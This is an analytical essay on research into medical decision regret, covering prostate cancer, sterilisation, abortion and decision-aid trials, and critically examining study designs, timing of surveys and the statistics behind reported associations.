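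Even the 37% may not all be due to function. The same step of the model also added how the men's side effects compared with their expectations, and a man who says his were much worse than he expected is already close to saying that he regrets the treatment. Adjusting for that answer would shrink the estimate for surgery even if function had no effect on regret. ProtecT's randomised results support the claim that surgery causes loss of function, but the evidence that loss of function causes regret is only correlational.

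Of the functions measured, only sexual function was significantly associated with regret. The odds ratio for regret was 0.65 (0.52 to 0.81) for a man at the upper quartile of change in sexual function compared with one at the lower quartile, so men who kept more function were less likely to have regret. The association with urinary incontinence was not quite significant (0.86, 0.73 to 1.01), and there was no sign of one with bowel function (1.03).

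### Worse than expected

The largest odds ratios in the study were for treatment turning out worse than expected. Among the 190 men who said that side effects had been a lot worse than they expected, 48% had regret, compared with 10% of the rest. Only 31 men said that the treatment had worked a lot less well than expected, and 71% of them had regret, compared with 13% of the rest. After adjustment, the odds ratios were 5.83 (3.97 to 8.58) for side effects and 5.40 (2.15 to 13.56) for effectiveness.

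The paper gives two lower limits for the second figure, 2.15 in the abstract and 2.51 in the text. The correct one is 2.15. The lower and upper limits should be equally far from the estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should equal the square root of their product. The square root of 2.15 × 13.56 is 5.40, which matches the estimate.

These associations are strong, but they leave much of the regret unexplained. By rough arithmetic, about 90 of the men with regret said their side effects were much worse than expected, and about 160 did not.

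Wallis and colleagues argue that unmet expectations contribute more to regret than lost function does, and that better counselling before treatment may therefore reduce it. This assumes that the men's answers reflect what they expected before treatment. The men compared results with expectations five years after diagnosis, in the same survey that asked about regret. A man might answer "a lot worse" because his surgeon was too optimistic, which better counselling could fix. Or he might answer that way because his side effects were severe enough to shock anyone, or because he is now unhappy with the treatment and remembers having hoped for more.

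Research on other operations gives reason to doubt such memories. *Do Patients Accurately Recall Their Preoperative Symptoms After Elective Orthopedic Procedures?*, a review of recall after surgery, describes 62 people who had lower-spine operations, more than 40% of whom later misremembered whether back pain or leg pain had been their main complaint. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, hernia patients who had recorded few symptoms before surgery later remembered those symptoms as 9 points worse than they had recorded. People presumably remember expectations less well than pain. Half of the patients interviewed for *I'd never have that operation again*, a study of poor results after foot and ankle surgery, could not recall any conversation before the operation about what to expect.

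Answers about expectations also closely follow the result of treatment. In *Determinants of satisfaction 1 year after total hip arthroplasty*, patients' scores for how far surgery had met their expectations correlated at −0.71 with their scores on a questionnaire about hip problems, so the two scores share about half their variation. Patients with better psychological wellbeing before the operation also reported more fulfilled expectations.

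Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026), in *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, did ask 419 German and Austrian men about their expectations before surgery. A year later, 54% said their erections were worse than expected, 23% said the same of their urinary control and 10% of the control of their cancer. These comparisons were again retrospective, and the team acknowledges that the outcome can influence them. Comparing each man's written forecast with his later result would be a better test.

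### Why 16% against 7% does not condemn surgery

The CEASAR percentages are a poor reason to avoid surgery, chiefly because the study did not assign men to treatments at random. Of the men under surveillance, 78% had low-risk cancer, compared with 43% of those who had surgery. The models can correct for risk group, which the team recorded, but not for why a man wanted surgery. If worriers were more likely both to choose surgery and to second-guess themselves afterwards, regret would be higher after surgery even if it had served them well.

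In high-risk disease the pattern seemed to reverse, with lower odds of regret after surgery (odds ratio 0.51) and radiotherapy (0.19) than under surveillance. But only seven men with high-risk cancer were under surveillance, so the confidence intervals are very wide (0.09 to 2.99 for surgery). The reversal is only weak evidence that the right comparison depends on the cancer.

Unlike surgery, surveillance also lets a man change his mind. One of the Clark scale's statements is "I wish I could change my mind about the treatment I chose", and a man under surveillance who feels that way can book an operation. In an analysis the team added afterwards, the regret rate was 14.7% among men who had moved from surveillance to treatment and 3% among those who had stayed. Some men in the surveillance group may not have chosen monitoring, since the team included anyone who had no treatment in the first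 year.

Five years may also be too soon to see the harms of surveillance. In ProtecT, metastases were about twice as common in the monitoring group as in the surgery group, but this was over 15 years of follow-up. And many of the low-risk men who had surgery in 2011 would probably be under surveillance if they were diagnosed today, so their regret is weak evidence of how men who have surgery now will feel.

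### Which losses, and whose decision

Other prostate cancer studies also link regret to physical results, but not always the same ones. Hirtsiefer and colleagues found more regret among men with worse sexual and urinary symptoms. Their abstract gives odds ratios of 2.8 and 2.4, while their table of results gives 3.7 and 2.2. A rise in PSA, the blood marker that can signal returning cancer, made no significant difference, but only 26 men had such a rise. The study counted a DRS score of 10 as "high" regret, a low threshold that a man reaches by agreeing, rather than strongly agreeing, with two of the favourable statements.

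*Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* (Haack, Krug and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the reverse of CEASAR among 108 men treated with two forms of radiotherapy. Regret was higher in men with worse bowel function (a correlation of −0.31), hormonal function (−0.29) and urinary function (about −0.20), but its correlation with sexual function (−0.16) was not significant. Radiotherapy is harder on the bowel than surgery is, which may explain part of the contrast. The rest could be chance, because the difference between −0.16 and −0.20 is negligible in a sample this small. Even bowel function accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in regret.

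Regret can also be linked to health problems that the treatment did not cause. In *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret Among Patients*, a cohort study published in 2025, men who had more additional illnesses at the outset were more likely to have regret a year after treatment. CEASAR showed no significant link between additional illnesses and regret.

Financial burden was also associated with regret, at least for a while. In *The Association Between Financial Toxicity and Treatment Regret in Men*, Joyce, Wallis and colleagues (2022) found that 32 of the 97 CEASAR men who reported a large financial burden at three years had regret (33%), compared with about 12% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.47 at three years but 1.19 and no longer significant at five.

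How a man reached his decision is more consistently associated with regret. In CEASAR, men who had participated more in the decision had lower odds of regret (odds ratio 0.77, 0.67 to 0.88), even after adjustment for treatment and later function. They had described their participation years before the team asked about regret, so regret could not have influenced their answers. Wallis and colleagues also cite work by Holmes and colleagues in which 12.1% of men who had discussed all the options with someone had regret, compared with 18.1% of the rest.

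Hirtsiefer and colleagues are the exception, finding that men with high and low regret were about equally likely (61% and 63%) to say they had shared the decision with their doctor. Whether regret correlates with taking part in the decision is a separate question from whether it is a fair test of taking part.

### Low mood

Depressed people tend to see the past in a worse light, so regret may partly measure mood. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* (Lunger, Meissner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,408 German men an average of 16.5 years after surgery. On a single DRS item, which asked whether they would make the same choice again, 10.9% said no. The rate was 22.7% among men who screened positive for depression and 9.4% among the others, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.32 (1.52 to 3.53). Worry about PSA tests was also associated with regret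 (odds ratio 1.88).

Regret was nearly twice as common among men with general anxiety as among the others (18.9% against 10.0%), but the association was not significant after adjustment for depression and the other factors in the model (odds ratio 0.68). Anxiety and depression often occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters when both are in one model. About four in five of the men with regret screened negative for depression, so depression does not explain most of the regret either.

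Another result from this cohort is harder to attribute to mood. Men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate at surgery had more regret than the other men (1.39). Lunger and colleagues suggest that some of them later learned that surveillance might have been enough. If so, learning about the alternative caused their regret years after the operation, without any change in their health.

Chhatre, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory of Depression among Prostate Cancer Patients*, used regret to predict depression rather than the reverse. The 743 men in the study had joined a trial of a tool for working out treatment preferences. Two years later, each extra point of regret on a 100-point scale was associated with a 4% higher risk of high depression. The team calls this a small effect, but if the increase compounds, a man with 25 more points of regret has about 2.7 times the odds.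 Regret and depression were measured at the same visit, so the data would look the same whichever one caused the other.

Some studies find no link between regret and mood. Shen and colleagues expected distressed patients to regret spinal surgery more but did not find this, though with only 112 patients they could have missed a moderate effect. In CEASAR, the adjusted odds ratio for regret associated with change in emotional wellbeing was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.12).

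### Does regret come first, or anxiety?

To find out which comes first, researchers have to measure both more than once. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* followed 227 people in Shanghai who were making medical decisions for a relative with a prolonged disorder of consciousness. They answered questions one, three and six months after the relative lost consciousness. The researchers then fitted a cross-lagged model, which for anxiety (A) and regret (R) at two successive interviews has this form:

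A₂ = a × A₁ + b × R₁ + error

R₂ = c × R₁ + d × A₁ + error

The terms a and c account for people's tendency to stay much as they were. The term b shows whether, among relatives who were equally anxious at one interview, those with regret were more anxious at the next. The term d shows whether, among relatives with equal regret at one interview, those who were more anxious had more regret at the next.

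| Path | Month 1 to month 3 | Month 3 to month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret to later anxiety | 0.327 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Anxiety to later regret | 0.113 | 0.052 |
| Regret to later depression | 0.321 | 0.120 (not significant) |
| Depression to later regret | 0.094 | 0.044 (not significant) |

In the first interval, regret and anxiety seem to influence each other. The estimates of 0.327 and 0.113 don't show that regret has the stronger influence, because the model treated regret as a yes or no (a DRS score above 25) and anxiety as a score from 0 to 21. The study reports that only anxiety predicted regret after month three, but the two estimates for that interval are nearly equal (0.052 and 0.058) and differ mainly in precision. This is weak evidence for the study's suggestion that the first three months are a critical window for helping relatives.

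The design establishes an order in time, which a single survey cannot do, but it does not rule out a common cause. Suppose a woman consented to an operation for her father, and he shows no sign of waking. She becomes anxious at once, and over the following weeks she starts to wonder whether she should have refused. Her anxiety comes first and predicts her regret, but his condition caused both. The model included no measure of the patient's condition or any other outside factor, and the researchers describe their results as associations in time, not established causes.

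A basic cross-lagged model also mixes changes within a person with lasting differences between people, so some of these paths can appear because some people are habitual worriers, even if neither feeling affects the other. The anxiety model fitted the data imperfectly, with an RMSEA of 0.130, above the study's own limit of 0.08.

### Two questionnaires, one feeling

Two scores sometimes correlate because they partly measure the same thing. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, surveyed 309 people in China who had recently had a device placed in a vein for cancer treatment. For every 10 extra points of decisional conflict, the chance of belonging to the high-regret group was 5.3 percentage points higher.

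But the patients filled in both questionnaires at the same sitting, up to three months after the device went in. Guo and colleagues warn that conflict remaining after a decision may overlap with regret, particularly in the questions about uncertainty and whether the decision was good. A woman whose device keeps blocking will probably express doubt on both forms. The correlation would then show only that patients answer consistently, not whether uncertainty beforehand leads to regret. The team recommends measuring conflict before the decision and regret later.

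Scores on all three parts of the study's 18-item regret questionnaire rose together from the low-regret group to the high-regret group. Patients may really have regretted everything the questionnaire covered, or their general feeling about the device may have influenced all their answers. The high-regret group had only 28 people, too few to show finer patterns.

### Five influences on one score

A man who scores 60 may have been poorly advised, unlucky, over-optimistic or depressed, and his doctor cannot tell which from the score alone. The evidence is strongest where researchers recorded the influence well before they asked about regret. CEASAR did this for physical outcomes and found that men who reported health problems from treatment at six months had higher odds of regret at five years (odds ratio 1.62, 1.14 to 2.31). None of these studies deliberately changed an influence to see whether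 it affected regret, so they all report associations.

| Influence | Main evidence | When researchers measured it | Chief doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | More regret after surgery than under surveillance (Wallis and colleagues, 2.40) | Years before regret | Men were not randomised, and the pattern may reverse in high-risk disease |
| Process | Less regret with more participation (Wallis and colleagues, 0.77) or a shared decision (Lunger and colleagues, 0.59) | Years before regret in CEASAR, but from memory in the German cohort | Hirtsiefer and colleagues found no difference |
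| Outcome | More regret with lost sexual function (Wallis and colleagues) or bowel function (Haack and colleagues) | Mostly together with regret | Studies disagree about which losses count |
| Expectation | More regret when side effects were much worse than expected (Wallis and colleagues, 5.83) | Together with regret, from memory | The answer may reflect the outcome, or regret itself |
| State of mind | More regret with depressive symptoms (Lunger and colleagues, 2.32) | Mostly together with regret | Direction is uncertain, and some studies find no link |

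## How soon after a decision should people be asked?

A man who has surgery for early prostate cancer may leak urine at six weeks and be dry at a year. His erections may recover more slowly or not at all, and the cancer may come back after ten years or never. If his clinic sends him the DRS at six weeks, he will judge the decision when its worst side effect may be temporary and its main benefit is years away. If the clinic waits fifteen years, he will know far more about how the operation turned out, but by then he may have lost his wife or read about men who avoided surgery, and his answer will reflect that too. No date in between avoids both problems, because the harms and benefits appear at different times.

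Published guidance on when to use the Decision Regret Scale is brief. The PhenX Toolkit protocol, which cites the scale's user manual as its source, calls for measuring regret when the person can reflect on the effects of the decision. Neither the protocol nor the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's page for the scale specifies an interval. Brehaut and colleagues recommended the scale as an indicator of regret at a given point in time, which leaves open whether the score would change over time.

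The PhenX advice is sensible but hard to apply when a decision's effects are spread over years. One of its examples is agreeing to receive secondary findings, which are genetic results unrelated to the reason for the test. A woman who learns that she carries a gene variant that raises her risk of a disease can start worrying immediately, but any benefit from catching it early may be decades away.

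Researchers have asked at very different times. In the nine studies of fertility decisions that Gonçalves reviewed, women completed the DRS anywhere from shortly after the decision to 11.6 years later. The decision aid trials among them measured regret after about a month and again after six to twelve months. Gonçalves notes that some researchers want to treat immediate and delayed regret as different things. The difference is large for these women, because someone who decides against freezing her eggs before chemotherapy cannot know a month later whether she will want a child, or whether she will be able to have one without frozen eggs.

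Timing may also favour one kind of choice over another. According to research cited in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, people more often recall regrets about things they did when looking back over the past week, and about things they didn't do when looking back over the past year. If the same holds for medical decisions, an early questionnaire would make surgery look worse than surveillance, and a late one might do the reverse. But this research compared the regrets people happened to recall, and didn't follow individual decisions over time.

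### Six, twelve and eighteen months

In *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* (2021), Hilger, Schostak and colleagues followed 176 men from 33 German urology clinics and practices. At the start, 100 were under surveillance and 76 were about to have surgery or radiotherapy. The men completed the DRS 6, 12 and 18 months after their first questionnaire. The team counted any score above 5 as at least some regret, a much lower threshold than the usual 25.

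| | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a regret score | 107 | 129 | 132 |
| Mean score, all men | 12.5 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Mean score, surveillance | 9.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean score, surgery or radiotherapy | 14.1 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| Some regret, all men | 47.7% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| Some regret, surveillance | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% |
| Some regret, surgery or radiotherapy | 50.7% | 48.3% | 55.3% |

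The numbers in the first row are calculated from the counts and percentages in the paper. They show that a different set of men answered each time, so even changes in the group's regret are uncertain. The apparent dip of seven percentage points at one year, after which regret returns, is well within chance for samples of this size.

Hilger and colleagues found no significant difference in regret between surveillance and treatment at six months, but they did find one at 12 and 18 months. The lack of a significant difference at six months is probably due more to the small sample than to how regret develops, because the gap between the average scores hardly changed, at 5.1, 6.0 and 5.2 points. The gap in the share of men with some regret did widen, from about 10 percentage points to about 24. But only 34 men under surveillance had a regret score at six months, so if four of them had answered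 differently, their share would have moved by about 12 points.

There is better evidence that the causes of regret depend on when people are asked. Men who had felt rushed when choosing a treatment had higher odds of regret at 18 months (odds ratio 2.28, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.99). At 12 months the association was not quite significant. Hilger and colleagues suggest that men at first see side effects as temporary, and blame a hurried decision only once the side effects persist. One man who had surgery wrote at 18 months that he had "decided too quickly". The lower end of the confidence interval is barely above 1, so a larger study should test whether the pattern holds.

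The men also changed treatment during the study. By 18 months the surveillance group had shrunk from 100 to 58 and the treated group had grown from 76 to 102, although only 16 men had dropped out. Hilger and colleagues grouped the men by the treatment they had received at each date. This describes their current situation accurately but changes which men are being compared. If a man became unhappy with surveillance and had surgery, his regret was then counted in the treated group. The study also measured time from the first questionnaire, so a man who had surgery in month 11 answered the "12-month" questions a few weeks after his operation.

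### The same percentage, different people

In CEASAR, 13% of men had significant regret at five years, similar to the rate at three years. This shows only that about as many men stopped regretting their treatment as started in between, so it doesn't establish that regret settles early and lasts.

Suppose 130 of 1,000 people regret a choice at year three and 130 regret it at year five. The number who regret it at both times could be anything from 0 to 130:

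| Regret at both times | Regret only at year three | Regret only at year five | Regret at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 260 |

The regret rate holds steady at 13% in every row, but the rows call for different responses. In the first row, a doctor who identified the patients needing help at year three would miss nobody at year five. In the last row, everyone who regretted the choice at year three has recovered by year five, and 130 people who had seemed content now regret it. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by linking each person's answers over time and reporting how many people changed.

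Few of these studies report how many patients moved into or out of regret. Hilger and colleagues planned a test comparing the two numbers, but their results section gives the test's outcome only for erections. Lunger and colleagues measured regret only once in their survey of German men after prostate surgery, and found it in 10.9%. *Prostate cancer‐related anxiety among long‐term survivors after radical prostatectomy* (Meissner, Peter and colleagues, 2022) found regret in 10.8% of 2,903 men from the same database. Many of the same men probably answered both surveys, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first.

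Meissner and colleagues measured anxiety in 2015 and again in 2020, but regret only in 2020. They list regret among the predictors of anxiety about PSA tests "5 years later", but the men reported both in the same year, so the data cannot show which came first. Asking twice let the researchers learn much more about anxiety. Average anxiety about the cancer was nearly stable over the five years, and a man's level in 2015 was the strongest predictor of his level in 2020, so to a fair extent the same men were anxious both times.

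The best evidence on how individuals' regret changes over time comes from an earlier study by the same German group, which Lunger and colleagues cite as evidence that regret does not fade by itself. The group surveyed 1,003 men about seven years after surgery and again 13 years later, in 2020. The share reporting regret rose from 9% to 12%. After adjustment for other factors, men who reported regret the first time had 6.4 times the odds of reporting it the second time (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.5).

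Because regret was rare, an odds ratio of 6.4 is compatible with a great deal of turnover. If the unadjusted odds ratio were about the same, roughly 35 of the 90 men with regret in 2007 would still have had it in 2020. On this rough estimate, they would have been outnumbered by about 85 men who had regret in 2020 but not in 2007. Some of this turnover would be measurement error, but the figures still do not fit the idea that a patient's regret is settled within a few years.

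Late surveys also lose respondents. Of the 5,797 men whom Lunger and colleagues contacted, 58.7% returned the questionnaire. The nonrespondents had a lower quality of life and had more often left the treatment decision to their doctor. Among the men who replied, both were associated with more regret. The nonrespondents' cancers had also more often spread beyond the prostate, which was associated with slightly less regret among the men who replied. The nonrespondents probably had more regret overall, but the data cannot show how much more.

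### Ever regretted, or regrets now

The last column of the example above shows cumulative regret, which counts everyone who regretted the choice at least once. It can only stay level or rise as a study goes on, even if everyone who regrets the choice later changes their mind. Point prevalence, which counts only those who regret the choice at a given time, can also fall. In the example, cumulative regret is between 13% and 26%, while point prevalence is 13% on both dates.

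The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) followed women who had an operation to close their fallopian tubes and so prevent pregnancy. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985) reported early results for 5,022 women. Of these, 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two years.

*Poststerilization regret* (1999) covered the full cohort of 11,232 women, who were sterilized between 1978 and 1987 at ages 18 to 44. The probability of expressing regret in at least one interview within 14 years was 20.3% for women sterilized at 30 or younger and 5.9% for older women.

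The researchers estimated these probabilities with life tables. At each interview they consider only the women who are still in the study and have not yet expressed regret, and work out the share, h, who now express it for the first time. The cumulative probability after k interviews is

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

Even a low yearly rate of new regret adds up. If 1.6% of the women who had not yet expressed regret did so each year, the total after 14 years would be about 20%. The method also counts women who leave the study early, up to the point when they leave, on the assumption that they would have kept answering like those who stayed.

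The 2.7% and 20.3% figures from CREST can't be read as a rise in regret over time, because they cover different groups and count regret differently. The first is for women of all ages who had regret at the two-year interview, and the second is for younger women who expressed it at any interview over 14 years. Some of those younger women may have expressed regret at only one interview. But the two-year figure clearly missed a lot of later regret. A woman who has the operation at 24 might meet a new partner or lose a child at any time in the next two decades or so, and a researcher who stops asking after two years learns little about how she will feel then.

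Regret also varied with how recently the women had given birth. Among those aged 30 or younger, cumulative regret was 22.3% if they had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth, 8.3% if they waited eight years or more, and 6.3% if they had never given birth. As in the German study of rushed men, the factors linked to regret depended on when the researchers asked, but here almost every characteristic in the 1985 analysis was less closely associated with regret at two years than at one.

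CREST also recorded whether women asked about reversing the operation and whether they obtained a reversal. Schmidt (2000), in *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization*, reports that the cumulative probability of asking for information about reversal was 14.3% over 14 years. For women who were 18 to 24 when sterilized, it was 40.4% (95% confidence interval 31.6% to 49.2%). Only 1.1% of all the women obtained a reversal.

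Behaviour has an advantage over a questionnaire because a woman who asks how to undo her operation does so without a researcher's prompting. But neither figure measures regret directly. Asking takes little effort, and a woman may ask out of curiosity or because a new partner wants children. Reversal requires another operation, which may not restore fertility, so many women with deep regret will never have one. The true rate of lasting regret probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

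### Five years of interviews

The Turnaway study followed women after an abortion and interviewed them far more often than most regret studies do. The interviews took place a week after the abortion and then every six months, according to *Women rarely regret decision to get abortion*, a Reuters Health report (Rapaport, 2020). *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015) covers the first three years for 667 women recruited at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010. Some had the abortion in the first trimester and others near the clinic's time limit. *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) extends the follow-up to five years.

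The researchers asked women whether the abortion had been the right decision and, separately, how they felt about it. The estimated probability that a woman would call it the right decision stayed above 99% throughout the first three years. It was lower for women who had found the decision harder (adjusted odds ratio 0.46) or whose pregnancy had been more planned (0.71). However, both their positive and negative emotions weakened as time passed. ANSIRH (2020), the research group that ran the study, reports in its press release that 84% of women had either positive feelings or none at five years, and that it found no sign of regret emerging over time.

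The DRS combines statements about whether a decision was right with one about feeling regret. If feelings of regret fade while judgments stay the same, DRS scores can fall over the years even though nobody has changed their mind about the decision. The Turnaway study did not use the DRS, so its percentages should not be compared with DRS rates.

*Decision rightness and relief predominate over the years following an abortion*, Steinberg's commentary on the five-year results, gives two figures that seem to conflict. At each interview 95% of women felt that the decision had been right, yet the predicted probability of feeling this way at five years was 99%. The type of model probably explains the difference. The three-year analysis used mixed-effects models, which can estimate the probability for a typical woman. The average over all women is lower because a minority were much less sure. If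 the typical woman's probability is 99% and women vary around her with a standard deviation of 2 on the model's log-odds scale, the average is about 95%.

The 95% is the better figure for how many women agreed at any one time, but it does not show whether the other 5% were the same women at each of the eleven interviews. The share who ever doubted the decision could be anywhere from 5%, if they were the same women throughout, to more than half, if they were different women each time. It is probably much nearer 5%, since a woman's answers at successive interviews tend to be alike, but only a count of individual women would give the actual share.

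### When people change their standards

Patients' answers can also change because the standards by which they rate their own health change, which psychologists call response shift. A man who would have called a daily pad for leaking urine a disaster before surgery may call it a nuisance five years later, although he leaks just as much. He then has less to regret, so his regret score will fall even though the quality of his decision hasn't changed.

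Hilger and colleagues' data may include an example. At 18 months, 71% of the treated men had moderate to severe trouble with erections, compared with 43% of the men under surveillance, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their sex lives. The treated men may have adjusted to their loss, but much of the convergence came from falling satisfaction among the men under surveillance, which Hilger and colleagues attributed to the strain of living with an untreated cancer.

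Researchers look for response shift with a "then-test". They ask patients to rate their health before treatment and again afterwards, when they also ask them to re-rate how they were before treatment. Suppose a woman rates her pain as 60 out of 100 before an operation and 40 after it, and now puts her earlier pain at 75. She has improved by 20 points from her original rating, but by 35 points by her present standards. Researchers using the then-test attribute the 15-point difference to response shift.

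The method's weakness is that it assumes the patient remembers her old pain correctly. The hernia patients who remembered their symptoms as worse than they had recorded may have come to judge symptoms by a stricter standard once they felt well, or they may have misremembered. The two ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

Regret is even harder to test this way, because nobody can rate their regret before making the decision. Researchers could ask patients at year five how much regret they had felt at year one and compare the answer with their original rating, but a mismatch would again reflect either a change in the patients' standards or faulty memory.

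Lunger and colleagues describe reasons why regret might fall or rise in the years after surgery. Older men may get used to their impairments, or expect to decline with age anyway, which should reduce regret. Others learn of gentler treatments they might have had, which should increase it. In the study, time since surgery made no significant difference to regret. The two effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been weak.

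### Choosing the dates

These studies support asking people more than once, at fixed times chosen to match when the decision's consequences appear. None of the studies randomly assigned patients to be asked at different times, so the argument relies on what asking at a single date missed. Prostate cancer patients should be asked after side effects have had time to improve, probably at a year or more, and again much later, because the difference in metastases in ProtecT emerged over 15 years. For sterilisation, follow-up has to cover the years in which a woman might want another child.

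Asking people before they know the outcome is also useful. People choosing a bowel cancer test expressed regret before they had any result, so bad news cannot have caused it. If patients answer both before and after getting their results, researchers can compare the two scores.

The interval should start from the same event for everyone. Hirtsiefer and colleagues asked all their patients one year after surgery, when the mean DRS score was 9.0. Lunger and colleagues asked men an average of 16.5 years after surgery, but the men's operations were many years apart. If a patient later switches treatment, researchers need to record the date of the switch and say which decision the questions are about.

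Each extra questionnaire makes more people drop out and can lead patients to reopen a decision they may have been at peace with. The DRS is also too imprecise to show small changes in one person. Researchers could ask a small subsample again a week or two after each date to see how many people switch between regret and no regret by chance, and then estimate how much of the switching between year one and year five is real.

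## Do better-informed decisions lead to less regret?

Decision aids leave patients better informed, but trials have not shown that they reduce regret. Randomised trials give the best evidence on this question, because the other evidence linking regret to how patients make decisions comes from cohorts such as CEASAR. Men in that cohort who had taken more part in the decision had lower odds of regret five years later. Taking part may have protected them, or confident men with supportive families may both ask more questions and brood less afterwards.

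In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a decision aid or usual care, so on average both groups have the same proportion of worriers, optimists and people who will have bad luck. The aid changes how one group decides. If regret reflects how well a decision was made, that group should report less regret.

The test depends on the aid improving decisions, which a trial has to check separately. It also measures the aid's total effect without separating the causes. A leaflet might reduce regret because patients think harder, or because more of them pick a treatment with milder side effects. Patients also usually know whether they got the leaflet, which could affect the regret they report.

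### What 209 trials found

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) pooled 209 randomised trials in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a Cochrane systematic review. The trials covered 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. Usual care in these trials ranged from nothing to general information or a summary of clinical guidelines.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials | People | Certainty |
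|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 | 25,492 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58 | 12,104 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55 | 11,880 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 | High |
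| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 | Moderate |
| Decision regret | 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 | 3,707 | High |

Every outcome in the table clearly improved except regret. Stacey and colleagues report high-certainty evidence of "no difference" in regret, though the interval also includes a small reduction.

They list regret among the adverse outcomes, not the benefits. Cochrane's summary for general readers, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, likewise calls regret an unwanted effect that the aids did not cause. Regret is treated this way because some doctors worry about telling patients too much. *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret* (Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, 2015) describes doctors who hesitate to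 share all the information on outcomes for fear of taking away hope or increasing regret.

The result is a strong answer to those doctors, because the interval rules out an average increase in regret of more than about 0.6 points. It is less decisive about benefit, because aids could still reduce regret by up to 3 points on average.

Reviews of single decisions have mixed results. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids for Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) pooled three trials that measured regret and found a difference of −1.55 points (−6.00 to 2.90), close to Cochrane's figure but much less precise. Healthy Male, an Australian men's health organisation, summarises a review of regret after prostate cancer treatment in which four of five studies of decision aids or educational programmes found significantly less regret. That is the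 best counter-evidence here, but the reviewers warned that the studies measured regret on widely differing scales. With only five studies, one or two unpublished studies that found no benefit could also change the overall result.

### How small is 1.23 points?

Regret scores often have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a difference of 1.23 points is about 0.08 standard deviations (1.23 ÷ 15). The average DRS score would fall by about 1.23 points if one patient in four changed a single answer from "agree" to "strongly agree". Both calculations use the published figures, but Stacey and colleagues do not report them.

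A trial needs a great many people to detect a difference that small. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 1.23)² ≈ 2,300

or about 4,600 people in all. The 22 trials that measured regret had 168 participants each on average, or 84 per group if they split evenly. A trial of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 6.5 points. When one of them reports that its aid had no effect on regret, readers learn little beyond the absence of a large effect.

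Pooling the trials makes the estimate more precise, but not as precise as a single trial of 3,707 people would. With the same standard deviation, a trial of that size would give an interval of about 1 point either side of the estimate, whereas the published interval extends 1.8 points either side. Either scores varied more in some trials than I have assumed, or some decision aids reduced regret and others did not.

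### A trial where the decisions improved and regret did not

Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, tested an online aid with German women aged 50 who were due their first invitation to the national breast screening programme. They wrote to 7,400 women, of whom 1,206 agreed to take part, and analysed data from 913. The programme sends every woman a brochure, and one group also got the aid. It used rows of small figures to show what happens to 200 women over 20 years with and without screening, including deaths, false alarms and overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. These women then sorted the facts into those for and against screening and rated how much each one mattered to them.

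| | With the aid | Brochure only |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge, just after the aid | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Informed choice, just after the aid | 61.5% | 28.9% |
| Informed choice, three months later | 39.8% | 30.3% |
| Attended the programme, by three months | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Mean DRS score, three months | 12.18 | 12.69 |

The decision aid doubled the share of informed choices at first, and regret differed by half a point between women who had the aid and those who didn't. Reder and Kolip write that most women had no regret, but the shares they report are below half, at 43% with the aid and 41% without it.

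Reder and Kolip also tested for measurement invariance, meaning that both groups used the regret form in the same way, which most trials of decision aids assume. A woman who has just learned about overdiagnosis may mean something different when she agrees that a choice "did me a lot of harm". They first fitted a model of the five answers in which the groups could differ, then required each statement to have the same link to regret in both groups, and finally required the same baseline level too. The CFI, an index of fit, fell from 0.952 to 0.948 and then to 0.946. Both drops were smaller than their limit of 0.01, so they accepted that the groups used the form alike.

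The model fitted poorly throughout by another index, the RMSEA, which was between 0.108 and 0.137, above the limit of 0.08 that Reder and Kolip give. So the aid did not noticeably change how women used the questionnaire, but a single quantity, regret, did not describe their answers well in either group. Xu and colleagues and Haun and colleagues found the same problem with the scale.

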